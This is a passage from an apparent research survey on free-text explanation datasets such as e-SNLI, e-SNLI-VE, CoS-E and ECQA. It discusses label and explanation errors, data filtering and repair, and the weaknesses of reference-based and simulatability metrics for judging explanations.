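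These proportions do not apply directly to e-SNLI. The VariErr items come from a different dataset and were selected from those on which people had already disagreed. The annotators, mostly computational linguistics students, explained labels they had chosen themselves, while e-SNLI workers explained labels they were given. The method also misses consistent mistakes, because an annotator who misunderstands a sentence in the same way twice will endorse the explanation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the same data statistically, using the two rounds to estimate item difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

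### Can a model find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how well each explanation supported its label, then ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. Of the top 100, 46 were errors. A ranking based on the other annotators' judgments found 47, and a random ranking would find about 15. A standard method that flags labels that are hard for a model to learn, and doesn't use the explanations, found about 24. The explanations therefore seem to help find wrong labels, although GPT-4 is also a much stronger model than the one used in the standard method.

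In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write the explanations as well as judge them. The four models were too permissive, justifying nearly every possible label for every item. They explained an average of about three labels per item, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. The models then scored their own explanations. The best of 12 set-ups found 31 errors in its top 100, fewer than GPT-4 had found by judging human-written explanations.

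Zuo and colleagues next tested whether removing errors improves training. They trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the VariErr labels and compared their predictions with the labels that 100 crowdworkers had given to other items. They scored the predictions using F1, which measures how often the predicted labels are right (higher is better), and KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted mix of labels is from the crowdworkers' mix (lower is better).

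| Training labels | BERT: F1 | BERT: KL | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without errors found by people | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without errors found by models (12 set-ups) | 0.586–0.642 | 0.170–0.246 | 0.629–0.676 | 0.159–0.279 |

Removing the errors that people had found worsened both F1 and KL divergence for both models. Removing the errors that language models had found raised F1 in every set-up but improved KL divergence in only one of 24 comparisons. Zuo and colleagues present this as evidence that language models can clean the data with less human effort.

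The results for human cleaning are harder to interpret. Annotators may be too quick to disown reasonable labels, in which case removing those labels discards legitimate variation. The crowdworkers' labels may also contain errors, since nobody had checked them. If some of the 100 crowdworkers made the same mistakes as the VariErr annotators, a model that has learned to avoid those mistakes will match the crowd less well. Comparing a model with labels that contain errors can't show whether removing errors helped, and noisy reference explanations cause the same problem.

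### Scoring newer models against e-SNLI

Researchers still use the e-SNLI explanations as references, and others have reused them in an image version of the dataset. In *LiTEx*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B explain the labels of the same 1,002 items. One set of prompts contains only the two sentences and the label, and another adds a description and an example of each of the eight types of reasoning. *LiTEx* compares each generated explanation with the human ones using BLEU and several other similarity measures, and keeps the score for the closest match.

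| Model | BLEU, plain prompt | BLEU, best prompt with reasoning types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.046 | 0.078 |

*LiTEx* concludes that the reasoning types help models write explanations closer to human ones. They may, but the examples could have the same effect because they show the models how e-SNLI workers write.

On the same scale, the label-first network that Camburu and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 0.224, more than four times the score of any newer model with the plain prompt. The studies calculate BLEU differently, so the exact ratio means little. But two-thirds of that network's explanations were wrong even when its label was right, and GPT-4o is unlikely to explain these sentences worse. The older network had been trained on the workers' explanations, while the newer models had not been tuned to imitate them.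 GPT-4o's explanations were also long, averaging 25 words with the plain prompt. In one explanation for the coconut example, GPT-4o wrote that nothing indicates any significant distance between the person and the pile. This supports the label but shares few words with any of the three references, one of which relies on the person being outside.

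## e-SNLI-VE: what filtering removes and what it leaves

e-SNLI-VE, the image version of e-SNLI, took most of its explanations from workers who had never seen the images. Its makers used automatic filters to remove explanations that no longer fitted, and measured how many bad ones each filter left.

### How photographs replaced the premises

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from an older dataset, SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs. Researchers could therefore replace each caption with its photograph and keep the hypothesis and label. A model must then decide whether the photograph entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) added the explanations from e-SNLI, and *e-ViL* introduced a filtered version under the same name in 2021.

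Some labels became wrong when photographs replaced captions as the premises, because a photograph shows details that a single caption omits. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" doesn't specify whether the couple are inside a church, so the hypothesis that they are was originally labelled neutral. But other captions of the same photograph describe sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the photograph contradicts the hypothesis.

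An explanation can fail even when the label is still right. For the caption "An Asian man kept company by his cat is cooking in his apartment" and the hypothesis that an Asian man is cooking, the e-SNLI worker wrote "Cooking in his apartment is cooking." This is thin but correct as an explanation based on the caption, since the hypothesis only leaves out a detail. It doesn't work for the photograph because it doesn't identify what in the picture shows that the man is cooking. The worker had no picture to look at. Do and colleagues counted this explanation as irrelevant. In a sample of 100 explanations from correctly labelled pairs, they found 57% relevant.

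### What each filter removed

*e-ViL* graded the explanations of 535 pairs after the merge and rated 42% as high quality (correct and relevant), 22% as medium (correct, but with an obvious better choice) and 36% as low (incorrect). Explanations with wrong labels, 19.3% of the total, were automatically rated low, so these make up more than half of the low-quality explanations (our calculation).

The team cleaned the training set in four steps. The first targets labels and the other three target explanations.

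1. **False neutrals.** RoBERTa, a language model trained on text inference, compares the hypothesis with each of the photograph's five captions. If its scores for entailment or for contradiction add up to more than 2, the filter drops a pair labelled neutral.
2. **Keywords.** The filter drops explanations that contain "synonym", "mention", "rephrasing", "sentence", "way to say" or "another word for". These usually refer to the wording of the lost caption. One explanation says that "child" is a synonym for "young girl", but a photograph contains no such phrase.
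3. **Uncertainty.** If RoBERTa's scores for the five captions diverge widely, the filter drops the pair. The team had noticed that such pairs tended to have bad explanations for contradictions.
4. **Similarity.** The filter drops a pair if the old caption and the hypothesis share too many words, with a ROUGE-1 score above 0.57. Explanations of near-identical sentences often just repeat both. The caption "A mother stands in a kitchen holding a small baby" and the hypothesis "A mother is holding a small baby" score 0.71 (our calculation).

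| After this step | Training pairs left | Wrong labels | Bad explanations | Share of the removed explanations that were bad (our estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge only | 529,505 | 19.3% | 35.7% | |
| False neutrals | 481,479 | 13.0% | 31.3% | 80% |
| Keywords | 459,353 | 13.4% | 28.0% | 100% |
| Uncertainty | 429,774 | 12.5% | 26.7% | 47% |
| Similarity | 401,717 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 48% |

The keyword filter removed 4.6% of the remaining pairs, and every explanation it removed from the graded sample was bad. The uncertainty filter cut the share of bad explanations for contradictions from 24.6% to 19.5%, and the similarity filter cut the share for entailments from 28.3% to 24.1%. But these two filters each removed about as many acceptable explanations as bad ones. The estimates for both are rough because each probably removed only about 30 pairs from the graded sample.

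Only the keyword filter checks the explanation itself. The others check the pair it belongs to, which is probably why they are less precise. The filters also miss obvious cases. For example, the explanation about cooking contains none of the keywords, and its caption and hypothesis have a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.56 (our calculation), just under the limit.

Together, the four steps removed 24% of the training pairs. We estimate that they removed 46% of the bad explanations and 12% of the others. About 100,000 bad explanations remain, or one in four of the explanations left after filtering.

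Even this estimate may be optimistic. In the graded sample, the first filter reduced the error rate of neutral labels from 39% to 24%. When the team checked the filter against new human labels for the validation set, the rate fell only to 30%. They report no such check for the explanations.

### Different standards for training and testing

For the validation and test sets, the researchers had crowdworkers relabel the neutral pairs and write new explanations while looking at the photograph. Three workers each chose a label for every pair, then highlighted words and wrote an explanation much as the e-SNLI workers had. Each batch of ten included a pair whose label the researchers knew, and the browser rejected the batch if the worker mislabeled that pair.

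The workers changed 39% of the neutral labels. Do and colleagues checked 150 of the pairs and disagreed with 12% of the new labels, mostly because the pairs were ambiguous. They gave the new explanations a relevance score of 83.5%. Many of these explanations mention the picture directly, as in "There are no apples or oranges shown in the picture, only bananas."

The training set was never relabelled, and nearly 24% of its neutral labels remain wrong after filtering. The test set is better, but only its neutral pairs were relabelled. Pairs originally labelled entailment or contradiction kept their old labels and explanations, and they supplied about two-thirds of the test explanations in the 2020 version. *e-ViL* justifies not relabelling these pairs by citing a reported label error rate below 1%, yet its own audit found error rates of 9.7% for entailment and 8.6% for contradiction. It suggests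 that ambiguity may explain the difference.

Errors also remain in the filtered version. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) shows an example labelled entailment that pairs a photograph of a person on a swing with the hypothesis "a plane is flying".

*e-ViL* compared the filtered references with those of VCR, whose questions are about film scenes, and VQA-X, whose questions are about photographs. Crowdworkers answered each question and then said whether the explanation justified the answer.

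| Dataset | Yes | Weak yes | Weak no | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI-VE | 55.1% | 27.7% | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| VCR | 51.3% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| VQA-X | 66.3% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% |

Counting both kinds of yes, raters accepted 82.8% of the e-SNLI-VE explanations, 87.9% of those in VCR and 91.4% of those in VQA-X. This comparison probably makes e-SNLI-VE look better than it is. Raters saw only items that a model had answered correctly, and the team discarded ratings from anyone who chose a different answer. If a pair had a wrong label, the model and the raters would often choose a different answer, so its explanation would rarely get a rating.

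The task in VQA-X was also easier, because its explanations are often obvious from the answer. For example, a woman is surfing because she is riding a wave on a surfboard.

### Ten metrics against human ratings

The same ratings show how well automatic metrics identify good explanations. *e-ViL* had four models explain 300 items from each dataset, then compared the ratings with scores from ten metrics, four of them versions of BLEU. The table gives the rank correlations, from the best metric overall to the worst.

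| Metric | VCR | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.431 | 0.293 |
| METEOR | 0.113 | 0.186 | 0.438 | 0.288 |
| BLEURT | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| CIDEr | 0.093 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.245 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.399 | 0.238 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.034 | 0.142 | 0.412 | 0.236 |
| SPICE | 0.116 | 0.162 | 0.407 | 0.235 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.039 | 0.139 | 0.383 | 0.224 |
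| BLEU-1 | 0.032 | 0.123 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.373 | 0.216 |

The best overall correlation, 0.293, is weak. If scores and ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the better-rated of two explanations would have the higher BERTScore about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (our calculation). For the best metric on e-SNLI-VE, the figure would be about 57%. The overall correlation may also be inflated, because VQA-X explanations get both higher ratings and higher BERTScores than those for the other datasets, so some of the correlation comes from differences between datasets.

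Cleaner references alone would not fix this. Raters accepted more of VCR's references than of e-SNLI-VE's, but all ten metrics did worse on VCR. *e-ViL* suggests that VCR's explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. If the reference explanation for a girl's happiness is that she is smiling, an explanation that her team has just scored receives little credit, though both can be right.

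The metrics also don't take the image into account. The team trained GPT-2, a language model, to write explanations without access to the images. On e-SNLI-VE, it got a BERTScore of 81.1, compared with 81.7 for e-UG, the model that raters liked best. A third model, which received only a list of objects in the image, also got 81.1, although raters scored it 59.4 out of 100 and e-UG 68.9.

Pitta and colleagues saw the same problem with Llama 3.2 Vision. Its explanations had a BERTScore of 0.866 or 0.869, depending on the prompt, when the model was given the photographs, and 0.871 when the researchers replaced every photograph with a black rectangle. The model wrote about two people in basketball jerseys when it was shown one of these rectangles. A similarity score can detect such an invention only if the reference happens to conflict with it. *ExCritique* (2026) reports that newer evaluation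 methods check explanations for objects that are not in the image.

As models improve, scoring them against the references can also penalize better explanations. In the e-ViL study, raters preferred the references to the output of all four models. But in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (2022), Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues trained a model whose e-SNLI-VE explanations got higher average ratings than the references. They called for better datasets.

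### Training explanations worse than the model's own

Filtering worked even less well in e-δ-NLI, a dataset of explanations collected without crowdworkers. Its task is to say whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the hypothesis that a group is having a work meeting becomes more likely if we learn that the group is in a conference room. Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, generated candidate explanations with several language models, including one trained on e-SNLI.

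To choose among the candidate explanations, they trained a classifier on e-SNLI and measured its confidence in the right label given each candidate. They kept the top 10% for each item, about eight explanations. They then trained GPT-2 XL and BART on the filtered data and had crowdworkers rate both the data and the models' output. Each cell below gives the percentage for strengthening facts, then for weakening ones.

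| Explanations | Relevant | Factually correct | Explain the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered dataset | 39.5 / 42.5 | 31.0 / 16.0 | 8.7 / 11.8 |
| BART trained on it | 80.0 / 80.5 | 55.0 / 58.0 | 47.0 / 33.0 |
| BART trained without the filter | 94.0 / 93.5 | 39.5 / 25.0 | 49.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-2 XL trained on the filtered data | 33.5 / 60.0 | 52.5 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 4.5 |

BART's explanations were several times as likely to explain the label as the ones it was trained on. Only 7.1% of the filtered data came from the model trained on e-SNLI, but raters found about 64% of those explanations useful, and BART mostly copied their format. Nearly all of BART's 160 successful explanations followed a few templates. The most common template for strengthening facts was "X implies Y". Camburu and colleagues had removed this kind of sentence from e-SNLI as uninformative, so the raters' approval is a modest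 achievement.

The filter made BART's explanations more accurate, but it also made them less relevant and barely changed how often they explained a strengthening fact. It ranks candidates within each item, so if all of them are bad, it still keeps the best of them. It also rewards whatever makes the classifier confident, which may be a telling phrase rather than a reason.

The dataset then served as the reference for BLEU, which gave GPT-2 XL 33.0 and BART 13.2, even though raters had found that GPT-2 XL almost never explained the label. In the WT5 experiment, it seemed likely that a worse model could score higher by resembling bad references, but the experiment did not prove it. That happened here, although differences in length or style may also have contributed.

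### Filtering or repair

Cost is a strong argument for filtering. In the *e-ViL* study, 900 sets of ratings cost $108 to $117. At that price, having one person read each of the 529,505 training explanations would have cost about $66,000 (our calculation), and writing new ones would have cost more. Filtering kept over 400,000 pairs for almost no money. It also leaves the surviving items unchanged, so researchers can rescore a model's existing output on the smaller test set.

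The main objection to filtering is that it may remove difficult items along with bad ones. When captions give conflicting evidence about a hypothesis, the label may be wrong, or the pair may be one that a model can only solve by looking closely at the photograph. Dropping these pairs makes the dataset both cleaner and easier, so we can't tell from a higher score afterwards which change caused it.

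Filters can also favour a style. A keyword list removes any explanation that contains a listed word, even if the rest is good, and a classifier trained on e-SNLI tends to keep explanations that are worded like those in e-SNLI. A filter trained on people's judgments of acceptability addresses this problem more directly, but it reflects their tastes.

Finally, filtering creates a new version of the dataset, and scores on it are not comparable with scores on the old one. The 2020 test set of e-SNLI-VE has 17,574 pairs and the 2021 one has 14,740. Both have the same name, so anyone comparing results has to check the counts to see which version was used. Pitta and colleagues, for example, credit the dataset to Do and colleagues but list the sizes of the later version.

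Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer that people edit automatically collected explanations. They expect that full editing would have brought the 2020 version of e-SNLI-VE close to the quality of e-SNLI, and argue that checking even a small subset can reveal problems. Editing keeps difficult items in the dataset, but someone has to understand each one well enough to correct it.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to repair Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder dataset of 2,500 expert-level questions with answers and written rationales. Experts and language models checked every item, and 668 passed unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a further group decided between them. The researchers could not settle the remaining 689, so they marked them as uncertain instead of deleting them, which lets others report scores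 with and without them.

Among the items that did not pass, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. Invalid rationales made up 65.9% in mathematics, 66.4% in biology and medicine, and 70.3% in chemistry. The checkers could not decide about roughly three-quarters of those in engineering and the humanities.

After the repairs, the seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points of accuracy on the full text-only set, and their order stayed the same apart from a tie. On the items with a corrected question or answer, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Some of the gain may come from the repair method, since language models helped to find suspect items and propose corrections, which could bias the new answers towards those that models tend to produce. Do and colleagues found no such gain when they corrected the neutral test labels of e-SNLI-VE. Their model scored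 73.02% before and 73.18% after, although the second figure weights the three labels equally.

Zhai and colleagues also corrected the rationales, but this had no effect on the scores because the standard evaluation of Humanity's Last Exam uses only the questions and final answers.

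## Usefulness scores: judging explanations without a reference text

Some researchers avoid bad reference explanations by not using references. They show a reader the basketball question with and without an explanation, and measure how much more often the reader picks "full of air" with the explanation. The reader, called a simulator, can be a person but is usually a language model, since people are slow and expensive. Any wording that helps the reader can score well, and "rivers flow trough valleys" should score about zero.

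Wiegreffe and colleagues compute a simple usefulness score by subtracting a model's accuracy on the questions alone from its accuracy on the questions with explanations. In their T5 results, CoS-E's human explanations score 21.2 points on version 1.0 of the dataset and 19.0 on version 1.11. But an explanation can also score well on this measure just by naming the answer.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

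Hase and colleagues tried to control for explanations that give away the answer. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), has four steps.

1. Train a simulator, T5-Base, to predict the answer that a model or person gave. Hide the question in some training examples and the explanation in others, so that the simulator learns to use either one alone.
2. Show the simulator each test explanation without its question. If it still predicts the answer, the explanation counts as leaking.
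3. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both question and explanation.
4. Average the two gains, with equal weight for each group regardless of size.

As a formula, LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The gain over all 100 items is 19 points, but LAS is only (25 − 5)/2 = 10.

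The table compares human explanations with those of three T5 systems. "Accuracy" is the simulator's accuracy with the question and explanation.

| Explanations | CoS-E 1.0: accuracy | CoS-E 1.0: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.11 | 14.73 | 98.36 | 4.31 |
| T5, explaining every option before choosing one | 88.53 | 10.32 | 99.84 | 6.74 |
| T5, answering and then explaining | 92.31 | −1.31 | 99.97 | 4.34 |
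| T5, using the CAGE design | 82.21 | 3.76 | 93.87 | 0.55 |

The adjustment matters on CoS-E, where the system with the highest accuracy has the lowest LAS. BLEU would not have shown these differences, since it gave the first and last T5 systems almost the same score (7.14 and 7.12).

The CoS-E result is for version 1.0. Hase and colleagues avoided version 1.11 because about 20% of its explanations belong to a small set of unrelated duplicates. That is more than the 11% accounted for by the three best-known pasted strings.

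The e-SNLI result is fragile. About 97% of the human explanations leak, so roughly 300 of the 9,824 test items determine half the score, and each counts as much as 32 leaking ones (our calculation). When the researchers retrained everything with other random seeds, the human scores were 1.68 and 5.34, while the CoS-E score stayed between 14.73 and 16.16. With RoBERTa-Large as the simulator, the e-SNLI human score was −1.09. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty.

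LAS also didn't correlate well with the ratings that crowdworkers gave to 200 examples from each dataset. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, which is the effect LAS is meant to control for.

### REV: information beyond a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one. They turn the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two T5-Large models to recover the answer, one from the restatement alone and one from the restatement and the explanation. The score is the difference in log probability:

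REV = log p(answer | restatement, explanation) − log p(answer | restatement)

If the restatement alone gives the answer a probability of 0.6, an explanation that raises it to 0.9 scores log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. An explanation that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.3 scores −0.69.

| Dataset | Human explanations | T5 explanations, given the right answer | T5 explanations of its own answer |
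|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

On CoS-E, the model's explanations scored higher than the human ones when the model was given the answer. Chen and colleagues say that the model's explanations generally support the answer but add little new information, perhaps because the model learned from poor examples.

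| Question | Answer | Worker's explanation | T5's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a projectile ball have to be in to hit something? | motion | "if you stand still you get hit" (−0.14) | "a projectile ball can't hit anything if it's not in motion" (0.09) |
| What might you do plenty of when you watch a film with friends? | have fun | "when the working day is done" (−0.27) | when you get together with friends for a film, "you might do plenty of fun" (1.47) |

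The worker's second explanation is a line from the song *Girls Just Want to Have Fun*, so it was probably another pasted search result. T5's sentence is better only because it is about the question. It restates the question and answer, so it should score about zero, but it scores 1.47.

Jiang and colleagues found a related fault. In their study, repeating the question scored 0.436 on REV, compared with 0.284 for ECQA's human explanations. This is probably because the scoring models see the restatement but not the original question. A model can't be sure from the sentence about mushrooms whether the answer was "refrigerator" or "personal mushrooms", and repeating the question makes this clear. A human reader already has the question, so they don't need it repeated.

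REV's low score for e-SNLI is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute it to explanations that follow templates such as "A implies B", but the score is also limited because the restatement of an inference item, such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", nearly reveals the label. A log probability can't be above zero, so REV can't exceed −log p(answer | restatement). If the label already has a probability of 0.95 given the restatement, even a perfect explanation scores only 0.05.

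Another test makes CoS-E look worse. For each of 250 ECQA answers, the researchers found a knowledge-base sentence that contained the answer but didn't necessarily bear on the question. For "monarchy", the sentence was "Monarchies are countries." These sentences averaged 0.26, about the same as CoS-E's human explanations, while the ECQA explanations for the same items averaged 1.14. The comparison with CoS-E is loose because the scoring models were trained on different datasets.

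### Yao and colleagues: help with and without training

Yao and colleagues argue that a simulator's gain depends on whether it has learned to use explanations, so their measure, TREU, adds two gains:

TREU = (accuracy of a model trained and tested with explanations − baseline) + (accuracy of a model trained without explanations but tested with them − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy of a model trained and tested without explanations. On CoS-E 1.0, T5's baseline was 69.5% and its other two accuracies were 87.8% and 64.5%, so TREU is (0.878 − 0.695) + (0.645 − 0.695) = 0.133. TREU can range from −2 to 2.

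One of the datasets is ComVE, which asks which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | T5: gain after training with explanations | T5: gain without such training | T5: TREU | BART: TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.417 | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.483 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 0.183 | −0.050 | 0.133 | 0.252 |
| e-SNLI | 0.074 | −0.231 | −0.157 | −0.140 |
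| ComVE | 0.069 | −0.353 | −0.284 | −0.164 |

TREU ranks the datasets in the same order for both models, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that it is reliable. But the order partly reflects how hard the tasks are. T5 gets 90.7% on e-SNLI without explanations, so explanations can add at most 9.3 points, and they add 7.4. If we measure the share of the baseline's errors that explanations remove after training, T5's results are 97% for ECQA, 80% for e-SNLI, 60% for CoS-E 1.0, 58% for ComVE and 50% for CoS-E 1.11 (our calculation). By this measure, e-SNLI rises to second and CoS-E 1.11 drops from second to last.

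The negative scores come from the models that had never trained on explanations. On e-SNLI, T5's score was −0.483 for neutral pairs but positive for entailments and contradictions. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confuses the models and advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. This seems like bad advice if the explanations are for people. In one pair, the premise describes a man posing in front of an advertisement, and the hypothesis says it is a beer advertisement. A worker wrote "Not all advertisements are ad for beer." This explains why the pair is neutral, and models can use such sentences after training.

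The gain without training also depends on how researchers format the input. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, T5 lost about 11 points on CoS-E 1.11, while here it gained 0.2. From their accuracies, we calculate that TREU for CoS-E 1.11 would be 0.11 instead of 0.20.

### Can a dataset that people dislike help models?

Yao and colleagues agree with the raters in Sun and colleagues' study that ECQA is much better than CoS-E, but they disagree about what CoS-E's low ratings imply. Both versions of CoS-E get positive TREU scores, so Yao and colleagues regard its explanations as helpful to models despite the ratings. This is the strongest argument for keeping CoS-E, and the accuracy gains behind it are large.

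The argument applies only to models that have trained on such explanations, though they don't need many. When given explanations at test time, T5 got 87.3% after training on a tenth of the training data from version 1.0, and 90.2% after training on all of it. Yao and colleagues infer that training doesn't teach the model new knowledge from the explanations. The model did come to depend on them, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. Without explanations at test time it got 63.4%, while a model that had never seen any got 67.9%.

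TREU also does not control for leakage, and about half of the CoS-E explanations in the manual audit leak the answer. Jiang and colleagues designed the measure RORA to discount such leaks.

1. Train a small model to guess the answer from the explanation, and find the words it relies on most. A small model can't reason much, so these words are probably leaks.
2. Have T5 rewrite those words to suit each of the possible answers.
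3. Train a scoring model on the original and rewritten explanations, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others.
4. Subtract the log probability of the right answer without an explanation from its log probability with one.

They compared RORA with the other measures on CommonsenseQA questions. Each measure has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

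| Measure | CoS-E 1.11 | ECQA | Restatement | "The answer is X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.398 | 1.30 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| REV | 0.128 | 0.284 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| LAS | 0.198 | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| Plain accuracy gain | 0.235 | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.432 |

The plain accuracy gain is essentially the first half of TREU, and "The answer is X" scores higher on it than both human datasets. With RORA, CoS-E scores only slightly higher than a restatement and less than a third as high as ECQA. Yao and colleagues are therefore right that CoS-E helps trained models, but most of the help seems to come from pointing to the answer, which fits the raters' complaint that the explanations add no knowledge.

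LAS does worst in this comparison, although it was designed to control for leakage. It gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, which limits the influence of the leaking ones, but they still make up half the score.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, reject the assumption that an explanation should score badly for naming the answer. They want to measure whether an explanation is consistent with a model's answer, so they argue that the answer itself should get the highest score. In their tests on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, no existing measure met all three of their requirements, of which this is one. They blame the simulator's pretraining, because the score reflects what the simulator already knew as well as what the explanation contributes. Their requirement makes sense for checking consistency, but a measure that satisfies it can't distinguish an explanation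 from a label.

### The scoring models still need explanations to learn from

These measures score an explanation without comparing it to a reference, but they still use explanations in training. The REV models for CoS-E were trained on its human explanations, and the LAS simulator is trained on the same kind of explanation it later scores. Poor training explanations can therefore distort the scores.

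A scoring model can learn patterns that are meaningless to a person. Suppose a worker pasted "rivers flow trough valleys" whenever the longest option was correct. A trained simulator could learn that association and score the sentence as useful. Training on bad explanations can also teach a scoring model to give explanations little weight, which would lower the scores of good ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV needs high-quality human explanations for training. CoS-E's low REV score could therefore reflect bad explanations, a scoring model trained on bad explanations, or both.

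### Useful but false

An explanation can lead a reader to the answer without being true. One question in the study by Hase and colleagues is about John, who has bought a new water hose and finds his old one near his car. A model gave the explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." This is false, but it got the highest possible score for a single item because the simulator predicted the model's answer only when given the explanation.

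REV has the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues added noise to a model's input, the model answered that a day of housework leads to "backache" instead of "get tired". Its explanation, that someone with backache can't move "backwards or forwards in a straight line", scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for its explanation of the right answer without noise. Chen and colleagues also compared two large language models that reasoned before answering. GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's explanations scored slightly higher, at 0.99 against 0.92.

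Comparing the measures with human ratings would not reveal this fault. Hase and colleagues asked raters to judge how well an explanation supported the answer rather than whether it was literally true, and Jiang and colleagues told their raters to ignore factual errors. These instructions are reasonable for testing support, but agreement with the resulting ratings does not show whether the explanations are true.

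### Predicting what the model will do next

In a newer approach, the simulator predicts a model's answer to a different question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a model whether a patient has heart disease and why. A second model sees the answer and predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

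(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The method needs neither reference explanations nor simulators trained on them. Leakage isn't a problem either, since the simulator already has the answer to the original question.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five simulators. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

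Usefulness scores measure faithfulness, so an explanation that accurately describes a mistaken rule scores well. For example, if a model follows the false rule that no one under 50 has heart disease, stating that rule makes the model's answers easy to predict. The method also can't rate the explanations in CoS-E, because nobody recorded how the workers who wrote them would answer similar questions.

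Using large language models as simulators brings back the problem Chan and colleagues found. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had these models predict a classifier's output on items, half of which the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the class names scored over 70%, and explanations changed their predictions very little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods got the same average score.

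When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", an explanation that only named the class beat every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using several simulators, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve directly. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger simulators may behave differently.

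The same explanation can count as useful with one simulator and harmful with another, and a stronger simulator doesn't necessarily give a higher score. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate models trained to explain their own behaviour. The trained explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) says it is still an open question how closely any of these simulators resembles a human reader.

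## GPT-3 against crowdworkers: replacing human explanations with generated ones

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between crowdworkers' explanations from three datasets and explanations GPT-3 had written for the same items. When GPT-3 was given good examples to follow, people preferred its explanations to those in CoS-E by a wide margin and chose them about as often as those in ECQA, but they preferred the e-SNLI explanations to GPT-3's.

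### How GPT-3 wrote its explanations

The model was an early version of GPT-3 with about 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI had not yet tuned to follow instructions. The researchers did not train it further. They showed it solved examples in the prompt:

1. Draw between 8 and 24 examples from a pool of 115 training items. Each has a question, its correct answer and an explanation.
2. Add a test question with its correct answer but no explanation.
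3. Let GPT-3 continue the text, taking the most likely word at each step.

They did this for 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 250 SNLI sentence pairs, and drew new examples each time.

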